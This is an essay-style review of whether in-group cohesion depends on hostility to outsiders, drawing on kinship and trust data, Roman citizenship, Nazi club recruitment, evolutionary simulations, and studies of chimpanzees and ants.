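The argument works only if children keep their parents' morality. Suppose 1,000 loyalists grow in number by half each generation, while 1,000 universalists shrink by a fifth. After one generation there are 1,500 loyalists and 800 universalists. But if a third of the loyalists' children become universalists, there are 1,000 loyalists and 1,300 universalists. Faria and colleagues accept that culture changes faster than genes, but they doubt that universal ideals are attractive enough to win many converts. Their second cluster also makes universalism too easy to criticise, since someone can care about foreigners and still refuse to deal with those who cheat.

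Faria and colleagues are more convincing when they deny that loyalty requires hostility. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, defines tribalism as achieving cooperation within a group in a way that creates "insuperable obstacles" to cooperation between groups. They answer that people can put their own group first and still ally with others for mutual gain.

### Kinship and the reach of trust

In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the economist Benjamin Enke tested whether close cooperation within families comes at the expense of cooperation with strangers. He built an index, from 0 to 1, of how tightly kinship bound people together in more than 1,200 ethnic groups before they industrialised. A group scores higher if its people lived in extended families, if couples moved in with the husband's or wife's relatives, if people traced descent through only one parent's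 line, and if clans lived in their own districts. Enke then compared the scores with older descriptions of these societies and with modern surveys of their descendants.

The table gives Enke's estimate of the difference between the loosest and the tightest kinship, in standard deviations, which measure how widely cases vary around their average.

| What Enke compared | Evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
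| Acceptance of violence against outsiders, minus acceptance of violence against members | 61 historical societies | 1.3 |
| Trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances, minus trust in strangers, foreigners and people of other religions | 72 countries | 1.5 |
| The same gap in trust, between ethnic groups within a country | 21,813 people | 0.4 |
| Weight on loyalty and similar values, minus weight on universal rights and fairness | 28,432 migrants | 0.4 |

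In an earlier version of the work, Enke wrote that people in tightly knit societies distrust and cheat outsiders but readily help members in need. This counts against any simple claim that cooperation within a group extends to strangers. The societies with the closest cooperation among relatives seem to have trusted the narrowest circle of people. They also tended to govern themselves at the village level, while looser societies more often had chiefdoms or states above the village. This difference in government disappeared when Enke compared neighbouring groups in the same country.

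The first two rows measure gaps, which can widen because people accept more violence against outsiders or because they accept less among themselves. A society can therefore score higher without becoming more violent towards outsiders. Enke examined trust in insiders and outsiders separately, and found that tighter kinship went with more trust in family and neighbours and less trust in everyone else, especially the most socially distant people.

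The evidence has other limits. The comparison of violence rests on only 61 societies, described by ethnographers who worked, on average, around 1900. The migrants chose to fill in an online questionnaire. Enke found that kinship was tighter where malaria was common, so disease might have caused both the tight kinship and the distrust, though the results across countries barely changed when he allowed for it. Most importantly, trust is a belief about how others will behave, so people may distrust foreigners without ever harming them. They may also conquer foreigners they trust. Western Europeans, who had some of the loosest kinship in the data, colonised much of the world.

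Enke attributes the pattern to the rewards of dealing with strangers. People without a large clan had more reason to teach their children a morality that applied to everyone. This gave them little material advantage until the Industrial Revolution made wide trade and the exchange of knowledge far more profitable. Before then, tightly knit societies were about as densely populated as loosely knit ones, and afterwards they fell behind. If moral concern followed profit in this way, as Hume's account of justice would suggest, it may well weaken where strangers have nothing to sell.

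### How Rome made citizens

Enke cites evidence that the extended family played a fairly small part in ancient Rome. Rome also admitted outsiders on a scale that surprised its neighbours. After defeating the nearby Latin towns in 338 BC, the Romans gave some of them full citizenship and others citizenship without the vote. When a Roman citizen formally freed a slave, the slave usually became a citizen too. In about 214 BC King Philip V of Macedon, who was at war with Rome, told a Greek city that it should copy this practice, which he said had made the Romans strong enough to found colonies in many places.

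In 451 BC, as its allies were becoming subjects, Athens restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. It offered citizenship to a whole allied city, Samos, only in 405 BC, when it had almost lost the Peloponnesian War. The emperor Claudius compared Rome with Athens in AD 48, when he asked the Senate to admit leading men from Gaul. In the historian Tacitus's version of the speech, Claudius says that Sparta and Athens fell, despite their strength in war, because they kept the people they conquered at a distance as foreigners.

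A group that cares nothing for outsiders may still admit them if doing so benefits its existing members. Suppose 100 members together produce 1,000 units and have 50 weaker neighbours.

| What the members do | Total for those who share it | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the neighbours alone | 1,000 among 100 | 10 |
| Admit them as equals | 1,650 among 150 | 11 |
| Take a tribute of 4 from each | 1,200 among 100 | 12 |
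| Take tribute and suffer a revolt that costs 300 | 900 among 100 | 9 |

Members benefit more from admitting their neighbours than from staying isolated, and even more from exploiting them as long as the neighbours put up with it. When the neighbours might revolt, members benefit most from treating them as equals.

By the second century BC, Rome's Italian allies supplied half or more of its soldiers but had no vote on its wars and often got less of the conquered land. In 91 BC a Roman politician, Livius Drusus, proposed to make them citizens and was murdered. Many of the allies then rebelled and set up their own state. Rome won the war, but only after offering citizenship to every community that stayed loyal or quickly laid down its arms. Even then, Roman politicians tried to put the new citizens into a few voting districts, where their votes would count for less.

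Roman citizenship spread slowly through the provinces, partly as a reward for 25 years' service in the auxiliary forces. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave it to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire. The historian Myles Lavan estimates that probably no more than a third of free provincials had been citizens until then. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, thought that Caracalla wanted money, since only citizens paid the taxes on inheritances and on freeing slaves. Dio hated Caracalla, so his claim about the motive is not conclusive, but Caracalla had doubled both taxes.

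By 212 citizenship gave people less protection than it once had. In the first century a Roman officer called off the flogging of the apostle Paul when he learned that Paul was a citizen. By Caracalla's reign, judges punished citizens of low rank more harshly than soldiers, councillors and senators, and could have poor citizens beaten. Citizenship now extended to the empire's frontiers, but citizens were divided by legal rank. In 215 Caracalla's troops massacred people in Alexandria, many of whom he had made citizens three years before.

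The widening of membership stopped short of two groups, slaves and people beyond the frontier, and the table helps to explain both. Slaves were perhaps a tenth of the population, and their owners lived partly on what they produced. Freeing some of them gave the rest a reason to obey, but the tribute would have ended if all were freed. A large-scale revolt, like the one Spartacus led in 73 BC, had no realistic chance of making equality better for owners than slavery.

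People beyond the frontier had never become Roman subjects. Rome mostly gave citizenship to those it already controlled and could tax or recruit, so conquest usually came first. Julius Caesar's armies killed and enslaved Gauls in enormous numbers about a century before Claudius made his speech. Roman rule benefited the Gauls' descendants but not the people who died in the conquest. When a large body of Goths asked for refuge inside the empire in 376, the Romans let them cross the Danube, and corrupt officers sold them dogs to eat in exchange for slaves. The Goths rebelled, and two years later they destroyed a Roman army and killed the emperor Valens. Rome had turned enemies into soldiers and taxpayers before, but this depended on its officials seeing some advantage in it.

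### Choirs, chess clubs and the Nazi Party

A society can also narrow its membership to exclude people who once belonged, and the ties that help members act together can speed this up. Germany in the 1920s had unusually many clubs, and *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that the Nazi Party tended to gain members faster in towns with more clubs per person. Many scholars had supposed that the party recruited isolated people whom modern life had uprooted.

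"Bowling for Fascism" uses city directories to count 22,127 clubs in 229 German towns, leaving out political and religious ones. Sports clubs, choirs, gymnasts and animal breeders made up almost half. The paper matches these towns with a sample of surviving Nazi Party membership cards. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the party in towns with more clubs per head than the median, and about 28 per 1,000 in the other towns, a difference of 27 per cent. After adjustment for population and the shares of Catholics and industrial workers, a one-standard-deviation rise in club density still went with at least 15 per cent faster entry into the party.

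The Nazi party seems to have done much of its recruiting through personal acquaintance. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and an association of office workers. He joined the party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to win many new members. Another recruit had regarded the Nazis as criminals until he discovered that a quiet colleague he greatly respected was one of their local leaders. The figures fit these stories, since existing members added more to the party's later growth in towns with more clubs, especially before 1929, when most people had never met a Nazi.

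A town's clubs and its Nazi membership might still have had a common cause, such as an old local nationalism. Satyanath and colleagues therefore looked for a source of differences in club life that was older than the party. German states had restricted associations before the revolution of 1848, and the restrictions fell away differently from place to place. The researchers measured early club life by the number of gymnasts in each town in 1863 and the number of singers it sent to a festival in Nuremberg in 1861. Clubs tended to last, and towns that scored high on these measures had more of them in the 1920s. If the early clubs affected Nazi recruitment only through the later ones, the researchers can estimate the effect of clubs from the part of 1920s club density that the early measures predict.

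This method gave an effect two to four times as large as the simple comparison did. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only towns within the same state. They advise caution about the method because early gymnasts and singers might have passed on something else, such as aggressive nationalism. However, the measure of early club life did not predict votes for nationalist or xenophobic parties between 1890 and 1912, and many of the 1848 clubs had been liberal and democratic.

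The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment varied with state politics. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by how long the same government or party had stayed in office, and by how much of the time at least one of the main democratic parties had governed. In the less stable states, the Nazis recruited much faster where there were more clubs. The researchers found no such link in the more stable states, and in Prussia only a weak one that could be due to chance. Prussia's government banned Nazi demonstrations and uniforms and for long periods kept Hitler from speaking. Because there were only a few states, something other than stable government may explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that the same choirs and gymnastics clubs could help extremists under some governments but not others.

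The study measures party membership and votes, not violence. People joined the party for many reasons, and the study does not establish that towns with more clubs treated Jews worse. One of its checks is evidence against such a link, because towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s but did not have more clubs. Club life apparently did not come from hatred of outsiders, though it helped a party that hated them grow faster.

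### Bonding and bridging ties

The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Bowling Alone* (2000), distinguished two kinds of social tie. Bonding ties join people who are already alike, as in a gentlemen's club for landowners. Bridging ties join people from different backgrounds, as in a chess club open to anyone. In Satyanath and colleagues' summary, bonding ties may do harm because they harden existing divisions, while bridging ties should always do good.

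On this view, exclusive ("bonding") clubs should have helped the Nazis and open ones should have hindered them. Satyanath and colleagues sorted the clubs into these two kinds and found that both predicted faster entry into the party. The estimate was somewhat larger for bonding clubs, but in most of their tests the difference could easily have been due to chance.

A social tie can bridge one division and leave others in place. A chess club that brought a clerk and a factory owner together bridged a class division, but it might do nothing about the divisions between Germans and foreigners or between Christians and Jews. The Nazi Party also bridged classes, since it recruited from all of them. Ties across the divisions within a group can make the group stronger against outsiders.

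Ties between the groups in conflict may be much more protective. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared Indian cities that suffered repeated riots between Hindus and Muslims with similar cities that stayed calm. In the calm cities, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, unions and parties, whose members had reason to stop rumours before they led to killing. Varshney studied only six cities, and peace may have helped the associations to survive. However, he examined violence itself, so his evidence is more direct on this point than that of the German study. Satyanath and colleagues also classified clubs by type, without knowing who belonged to each one, so some of the clubs they called "bridging" may have had little mixing between social groups.

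### The people's community

In power, the Nazis promised a *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, in which shared blood would matter more than class, region or church. The party had already declared in its 1920 programme that only people of German blood could be citizens and that no Jew could belong. About 500,000 Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1% of the population. Within months of Hitler's appointment, gymnastics, chess and other clubs were expelling their Jewish members, often before any law required it. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away Jews' political rights and forbade them to marry other Germans. A 1941 decree stripped Jews of their nationality and property once they were outside the country, even if the regime had deported them.

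Those inside the new boundary received material benefits. A newly married couple could borrow up to 1,000 Reichsmarks from the state and owed a quarter less for each child they had. Workers went on subsidised holidays, and volunteers collected money and clothes for the poor every winter. The same offices handled both the care of members and the expulsion of others, often with the same forms. The officials who approved the loans also refused couples whom they judged racially or hereditarily unfit, and doctors sterilised some 400,000 people, most of them against their will.

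Schools in Nazi Germany taught the new boundary as a matter of morals. Buchanan and Powell, citing the historian Claudia Koonz, describe a manual that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". The rule was otherwise unchanged, and a child could learn real consideration for others from it. Buchanan and Powell also take Nazi propaganda that likened Jews to rats and bacilli as evidence that most Germans believed human beings as such deserve some consideration. Otherwise, nobody would have needed to persuade them that Jews were less than human.

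Historians disagree about how real the people's community was. Michael Wildt argues that Germans created it partly through violence, when crowds in small towns paraded Jews through the streets and onlookers who did nothing accepted the new division between the two groups. Sceptics reply that large differences in wealth and class remained, many people cooperated out of fear, and the phrase was mostly propaganda. They may both be right, since a promise of equality can attract people before it is kept, and people can join the same crowd out of fear or enthusiasm.

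Historians also dispute who paid for the benefits. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (first published in German in 2005), the historian Götz Aly argued that the regime bought ordinary Germans' support with plunder. The regime kept their taxes fairly low during the war, supported soldiers' families generously and let soldiers send home goods from occupied countries. He calculated that about 70 per cent of Germany's wartime revenue came from the occupied countries and the dispossessed Jews.

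The economic historian Adam Tooze replied that Aly had left out most of what Germans themselves paid, because the state had borrowed it from their savings. Tooze put the foreign share of the war's cost at about a quarter. Both percentages can come from the same accounts. Suppose a war costs 100, of which 28 comes from abroad, 12 from extra taxes at home and 60 from loans at home. The foreign share is 70 per cent of the revenue excluding loans (28 out of 40), but only 28 per cent of the cost.

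Aly answered that the regime meant to make conquered peoples repay the loans after the war, so Germans did not feel them as a burden at the time. That is a fair point about why people supported the regime, but Tooze's figure is a better measure of who actually paid, since Germany lost and the currency reform of 1948 left German savers with almost nothing.

Even the lower figure is a vast amount of plunder, and many ordinary people shared in it. The historian Frank Bajohr estimated that at least 100,000 people in and around Hamburg bought goods at auctions of property taken from Jews. But gain cannot be the main reason the regime drew the boundary where it did. It murdered psychiatric patients and poor villagers who owned almost nothing, and it killed skilled workers when its factories were desperately short of labour. Plunder better explains why so many members accepted the boundary once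 it existed, because people who had furnished their homes with a deported neighbour's belongings had a reason not to want that neighbour back.

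## Whether cohesion needs an enemy

The Nazis won support at home partly by attacking and robbing people they had defined as outsiders. Some writers think all groups work more or less like this, and that members cooperate only because they have outsiders to fight, fear or exploit. This claim is stronger than saying that a united group *can* harm outsiders, because it implies that a civilisation that stopped harming them would eventually lose its unity.

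In the historical version of the claim that cohesion needs an enemy, conflict between groups first made humans cooperative. In another version, a group stays united only while it has an enemy. In an economic version, members stay loyal because they share what the group takes from outsiders. The historical version is the least worrying, because a disposition to cooperate that began in war might survive a long peace.

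### Darwin and Alexander

Charles Darwin gave the historical version of the argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that a high moral standard gives a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe. But a tribe with many loyal, obedient, brave and sympathetic members, always ready to help one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes. Because tribes had always supplanted one another, he expected moral standards to rise everywhere.

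The biologist Richard Alexander, whom Wright quotes on amity within groups and enmity between them, thought Darwin's theory reasonable but put more weight on what individuals gain. *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* (Alexander 1985) describes "indirect reciprocity". If A helps B while C is watching, C learns that A is worth dealing with, so a reputation for generosity can make up for what A gave up by helping. Alexander also suggested that the historical function of group unity may have been "cooperation-to-compete" with other groups. If so, he wrote, people developed morality for reasons that we would now have to call immoral.

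Alexander did not conclude that morality must always serve this purpose. He expected small acts of generosity to strangers to become more common where outside threats encourage cooperation, but also where members' opportunities are growing and where people are accountable for what they do, and these last two conditions don't require anything like an enemy.

### How altruism and hostility could spread together

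Under Darwin's theory, bravery should gradually disappear from a brave tribe, because a coward shares in the tribe's victories and is less likely to die fighting. Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* to show how bravery might nevertheless survive.

Each person in the simulation has two imaginary genes, which combine to give four types. One gene determines whether a person is altruistic toward their own group, and the other determines whether they are tolerant of other groups or parochial, meaning hostile to them.

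| Type | Pays to benefit the group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No |

Parochial nonaltruists help to make relations hostile but won't risk their own lives in a war.

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally. The group gains 0.01 overall, but the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026. Parochial people, who are hostile to outsiders, forgo this gain. Within any group, therefore, tolerant nonaltruists do best and parochial altruists do worst.

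War can outweigh this disadvantage. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) sets out the rules. Suppose one group has 13 parochial altruists, the other has 5, and everyone else is tolerant.

1. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two tolerant shares. Here it is 1 − (13/26 × 21/26), or about 60 per cent.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. Here that is 8/26, or about 31 per cent, and between equal groups it is zero.
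3. The group with more fighters wins about 65 per cent of such wars, and the rest are draws.
4. Each fighter on either side has a 14 per cent chance of dying.
5. If the stronger group wins, everyone left in the losing group dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference in fighters, here 77 per cent. The losers can expect about 20 of their 26 members to die, and the winners' children take their places.

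The surviving and replacement members then share the benefits that altruists produce and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of each new generation moves to another group. Children inherit the two genes separately, so the rules do not link altruism to hostility. The simulation starts with 20 groups containing only tolerant nonaltruists and runs for 50,000 generations.

Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread by itself. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but the size of each group is fixed, so a richer group has no more children than a poor one. Parochial nonaltruists give up the gains from peaceful contact and conquer nobody. But a group with many parochial altruists can replace its neighbours with its own children. A single parochial altruist would still usually leave more descendants by being another type. The combination survives because groups with many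 parochial altruists mostly fight groups with few, so the benefits of victory go largely to other parochial altruists.

Choi and Bowles found that the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. War killed 3.6 per cent of the population per generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of a rate estimated for early humans from archaeology and studies of foragers. A population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Parochial altruists were rarer when groups were larger or more people migrated, because the groups then differed less from one another.

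If the simulation's assumptions are right, war could have been enough to make altruism spread. But the simulation cannot show that war was necessary, because it leaves out most other ways altruism might have spread. For example, generous groups cannot grow faster in peacetime and nobody gains from a good reputation, so it is unsurprising that the peaceful condition has few altruists. The simulation also has no courts or fines, so it does not apply to cooperation that depends on penalties.

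### Genes or culture

Choi and Bowles acknowledged that there was no evidence that their two genes exist. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, accept that the theory is logically consistent under certain assumptions about how often, how brutally and with what incentives early humans fought. They describe the evidence for those assumptions as mixed. According to Böhm and colleagues, critics have attacked the assumptions so heavily that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible.

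A cultural interpretation remains possible, in which people become more altruistic or more hostile through experience and teaching, within one lifetime or over a few generations. Choi and Bowles wrote that applying the model to modern behaviour would require adding such learning, since teaching can redirect or even override human parochialism.

On the cultural interpretation, exposure to conflict should raise people's regard for members of their own group and lower their regard for outsiders. Böhm and colleagues tested this in two studies, and each effect appeared in only one of them. They also found that the same person could be more biased against one group of outsiders than against another, which a model with a single trait for hostility does not allow. The two kinds of regard may therefore both respond to conflict, but separately rather than together as the simulation implies.

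### What chimpanzees gain by killing their neighbours

Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022), in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, mention two explanations for human cooperation that do not involve war: humans had to raise children together, and they had to find food together. Chimpanzees do not depend on either, yet unrelated adults cooperate to defend a territory. They travel silently along its borders in unusually tight groups. When researchers played a recording of a strange male's call, chimpanzees approached it only if at least three adult males were present. Like the groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation, they mostly attack when they are likely to win.

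Evidence from Uganda suggests how much chimpanzees can gain from killing their neighbours. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied the Ngogo community, whose members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. In 2009 the community took over 6.4 square kilometres of land where many of the victims had lived, enlarging its territory by 22 per cent.

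| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Infants' chance of dying before the age of three | 41% | 8% |
| Surviving offspring of a female who lived to 50 under such conditions | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Fruit had not become more plentiful in the forest, so the extra land is a likely explanation. The mothers probably ate better, and fewer neighbours were left to kill their infants. Wood and colleagues studied only one community and one expansion, and the small number of infants makes the size of the effect uncertain. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that killing outsiders can benefit a group's members.

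Killings between chimpanzee groups are limited evidence about human origins. Chimpanzees and human foragers kill members of other groups at similar rates, but *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* points out that nobody knows whether both inherited this from a common ancestor or each evolved it separately. The behaviour also varies among chimpanzee populations. Observers have recorded no killings between groups at Fongoli in Senegal, where the population is sparse and its members may rarely meet their neighbours.

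The Ngogo chimpanzees gradually split despite their victory, as Sandel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, two clusters began to avoid each other in 2015, and by 2018 they had become separate groups of 83 and 107. Over the next six years, the smaller group attacked and killed members of the larger one, with seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants.

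The researchers suspect that several adult males who died in 2014 had linked the two clusters. If so, the community's unity depended on personal relationships, and having a common enemy did not make up for losing them. Alternatively, the community may no longer have had much reason to stay together because it had already weakened its neighbours. But the split began six years after the conquest, and chimpanzee communities divide permanently only about once in 500 years, so a single case can't settle the question.

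### Unity in the face of an enemy

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner thought that loyalty to one's group and hatred of others arise together. He wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside" (quoted in Brewer, 1999, *The Psychology of Prejudice*). At about the same time, Georg Simmel argued in Germany that conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive and more centralised.

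In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, Coser (1956) developed Simmel's ideas but added conditions. He thought outside conflict unites a group only if its members already consider it worth preserving and believe the threat concerns all of them. Otherwise, the conflict is more likely to break the group up. Russia's experience in the First World War fits this well. Strikes almost stopped when the war began in 1914, but by 1917 defeat and food shortages had helped to bring down the monarchy.

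Coser wrote that a group in constant struggle demands its members' whole commitment and tolerates little dissent, so disagreements tend to end in splits or expulsions. A group with no such struggle can allow many small quarrels. People who oppose each other over wages may be allies over religion, which prevents a single major division from forming. On this account, a society can hold together without an enemy if its members' disagreements are spread across enough different issues.

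Coser also distinguished conflicts over something people want from conflicts that only release tension. In a dispute over grazing land, the parties may stop fighting once they find a better way to get what they need. People who fight to release tension can easily switch to another target. He expected the second kind of conflict to be more common in rigid societies, which suppress quarrels among their members. Such a society might badly need an enemy, though many different groups could fill that role.

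Conflict often brings a group's members closer together, at least for a time. A review, *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), reports that conflict affects emotional bonds within groups and encourages self-sacrifice. Lemoine and colleagues cite birds and mammals that become more cohesive and friendlier to group members immediately after an outside threat. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but was back to about 50 per cent two years later.

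Outside threats do not always increase unity. Rusch and colleagues summarise a study by Silva and Mace, who measured charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after an outbreak of violence. During the violence, people gave less to their own community's charities, as well as to neutral charities and those of the other community. Even if attacks reliably increased unity, that would not show that unity depends on them.

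Hostility might also support cooperation by keeping cheats out. Bairagya and Chakraborty, in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, model an ant species without queens. Most of these ants work, but some larger ones only reproduce and live off the others' labour. These cheats move between colonies more often than the workers, so killing immigrants removes cheats at a higher rate. In the model, this can stop the cheats from overrunning the workers. But the colonies are hostile to individuals who want to join, not to rival colonies that threaten war, and humans have gentler ways to deal with untrustworthy newcomers, such as probation periods.

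### War, taxes and tribute

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly connected war with the growth of government. He compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Rulers needed soldiers and money to defeat their rivals abroad, so they disarmed powerful nobles at home, counted their subjects and set up offices to tax them. Many subjects resisted, and some won courts, assemblies or legal rights in return for paying. This fits Turchin's account, in which fighting within groups declines as wars between them grow.

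Tilly's history supports the idea that war helped create internal order, but outsiders only partly paid for that order, because European rulers raised most of their war money from their own subjects. Most of the states that fought these wars also disappeared. Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Looking only at the survivors greatly exaggerates how reliably war built states. In nineteenth-century Latin America, governments paid for their wars largely with loans and customs duties, and most ended up with heavy debts and weak tax systems.

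Rome is a clearer example of outsiders paying. It took so much plunder after its victory over Macedon that from 167 BC Roman citizens in Italy stopped paying the direct tax that had financed their wars, and they did not pay it again for more than a century. Conquest had lowered citizens' taxes, which gave them a good reason to support more of it.

Exploiting outsiders is only one way to pay for loyalty. If 100 members each need 12 units a year to stay loyal but produce only 11, their rulers can take the missing 100 units from neighbours as tribute. The group no longer needs that tribute if output rises to 12 units per member, and it loses by conquest if the army that collects the tribute costs 150 units a year. The economic version of the claim is most plausible for groups that are poor, or whose leaders have promised more than the group can produce.

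### Peace inside an ant colony

Argentine ants almost never fight within their own supercolony, but they kill outsiders at its borders. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, describes a supercolony that stretches 1,000 kilometres through California and may have a trillion members there. Parts of the same supercolony live in Europe, Australia and Japan. If someone carries a worker from one of these places to another, the local ants inspect it for a moment at most and let it join them.

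Near San Diego, this supercolony meets three others along borders a few centimetres wide, and an ant that crosses one will almost certainly die. *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) reports that fighting around one of the smaller colonies killed at least 15 million workers in six months. The ants tell members from outsiders by smell, which depends mainly on genes.

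In their native Argentina, the ants form colonies only a few hundred metres across, partly because rival colonies hem them in. Moffett argues that colonies on other continents grew so large because they met no well-matched competitors. These colonies stayed united as they grew, and ants hundreds of kilometres from any hostile colony are as peaceful toward one another as those living beside one. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a group always needs a present enemy to stay united.

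A long peace inside the colony did not make the ants tolerant of outsiders. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, ants that have fought outsiders are more aggressive the next time. Yet workers from different supercolonies attack each other even if they have never met a hostile ant. A group can therefore stay hostile to outsiders for generations with nobody to fight.

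Like other social insects, the ants do all this without a moral sense. They have no leaders to frighten them and no belief that their own colony is better than others, and they cannot recognise one another as individuals. Moffett calls their colonies "anonymous societies" and applies the term to modern human societies too, since we also accept strangers as members because of shared signs.

The comparison does not extend much further. An ant normally keeps one colony identity for life, while a person can emigrate, convert or become a citizen. Worker ants pass on their genes through close relatives in the colony, so their interests rarely conflict the way human interests do. Two colonies also cannot sign a treaty or decide that a border war is not worth fighting. Argentine ants show that a society can keep internal peace on an enormous scale while killing outsiders, but not that people who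 cooperate on such a scale will behave the same way.

### Attachment without hostility

The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer argues that people can be attached to their own group without being hostile to others. Brewer builds on Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1954 that people become attached to the groups around them before they form opinions about particular outsiders. Those opinions can range from mild liking through indifference to hatred.

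Her explanation starts from the fact that humans can't survive alone. We have to share food, help and information, but anyone who shares with everybody will lose out to people who only take. A group with a clear boundary makes sharing less risky, because its members can expect help from one another even if they have never met. Members therefore need to know who belongs, but this doesn't yet give them a reason to attack outsiders.

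In 1976 Brewer and Donald Campbell published a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of the groups rated their own people as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than others. But the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was almost exactly zero. Sumner's theory predicted that the groups with the highest opinion of themselves would keep the most distance.

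Loyalty and hostility do seem to rise together when people see a particular group as a threat. Brewer cites a study of black South Africans by Duckitt and Mphuthing. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, the white group most closely associated with apartheid, but not toward English-speaking whites or whites in general. Sumner may therefore have described groups in conflict fairly well but wrongly generalised to all groups.

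Brewer thinks that attachment to one's own group can sometimes do harm. Members may come to treat their customs as the only moral ones and despise people who live differently. Two groups that keep apart can hold each other in contempt for a long time, but the prospect of closer contact may turn their contempt into hatred. She also argues that a common goal can make relations worse, because it forces groups to depend on each other before they trust each other.

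This evidence undermines the claim that attachment needs an enemy. But the East African study measured attitudes, which may differ a good deal from conduct. People can feel attached to a nation without being willing to pay high taxes or die for it, and an enemy might still be necessary to get them to make such sacrifices. The absence of hatred also doesn't protect outsiders from a group that wants their land.

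### A civilisation with no rivals

These views make different predictions about a civilisation that has defeated, absorbed or outlived all its rivals.

| View | What happens among members | How they treat any weaker outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict made people cooperative long ago | They stay cooperative, perhaps for many generations | With hostility, if that has also lasted |
| Only an enemy keeps a group united | They split, or unite against an invented enemy | As a convenient new enemy |
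| Exploitation pays for loyalty | They stay loyal while the tribute lasts or if they become richer | As a source of income |
| Attachment arises without hostility | They stay attached, mainly to smaller groups within the civilisation | With anything from sympathy to contempt, or with hostility if they seem to be a threat |

Choi and Bowles's simulation suggests that if peace lasts long enough, people become mostly tolerant of other groups but make few sacrifices for their own. A civilisation that developed this way would be safer for outsiders and less generous to its members. Alexander likewise thought that generosity to strangers was less likely to spread in societies without outside threats.

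Brewer's prediction about smaller groups comes from her theory that people want both to belong and to be distinctive. A group that includes everyone satisfies only the wish to belong, so its members will look for something narrower. This need not cause trouble, since someone can be loyal to a village, a profession and humanity at once. It becomes dangerous if the smaller groups believe their interests conflict, because members of the same civilisation could then come to treat each other as outsiders.

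The Roman historian Sallust wrote that fear of Carthage had kept the Romans disciplined, and that greed and faction took over after they destroyed the city in 146 BC. Machiavelli later argued on similar grounds that a republic should keep expanding. In 133 BC a group of senators and their followers clubbed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus to death, the first of many political killings in Rome. But Romans had quarrelled bitterly before Carthage fell, and they went on fighting dangerous enemies afterwards. The wealth from conquest, and disputes over who should have it, may explain the violence better than the loss of an enemy does.

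Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a strong counterexample to the idea that cohesion needs an enemy. From about 1640 to 1853 it fought no major foreign war and had almost no civil war. The shoguns did not need a foreign enemy to keep the regional lords obedient, because they made the lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages.

The long peace did not protect the weakest outsiders either. The Ainu, who lived on what is now Hokkaido, traded fish and furs with the Japanese. The Matsumae domain controlled this trade, restricted whom the Ainu could deal with, and put down a large revolt in 1669. In the eighteenth century, Japanese merchants forced many Ainu to work in their fisheries. The merchants did this for profit, and Japan's unity did not depend on it.

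## What experiments show about loyalty and hostility

The merchants who forced the Ainu to work in their fisheries wanted profit, but historical records rarely make motives so clear. A soldier who attacks a foreign village may love his comrades, hate the villagers or want their cattle. Experimenters can set what each action earns for the player, for other members of the player's group and for outsiders, which makes these motives easier to tell apart.

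### Two ways to help one's own group

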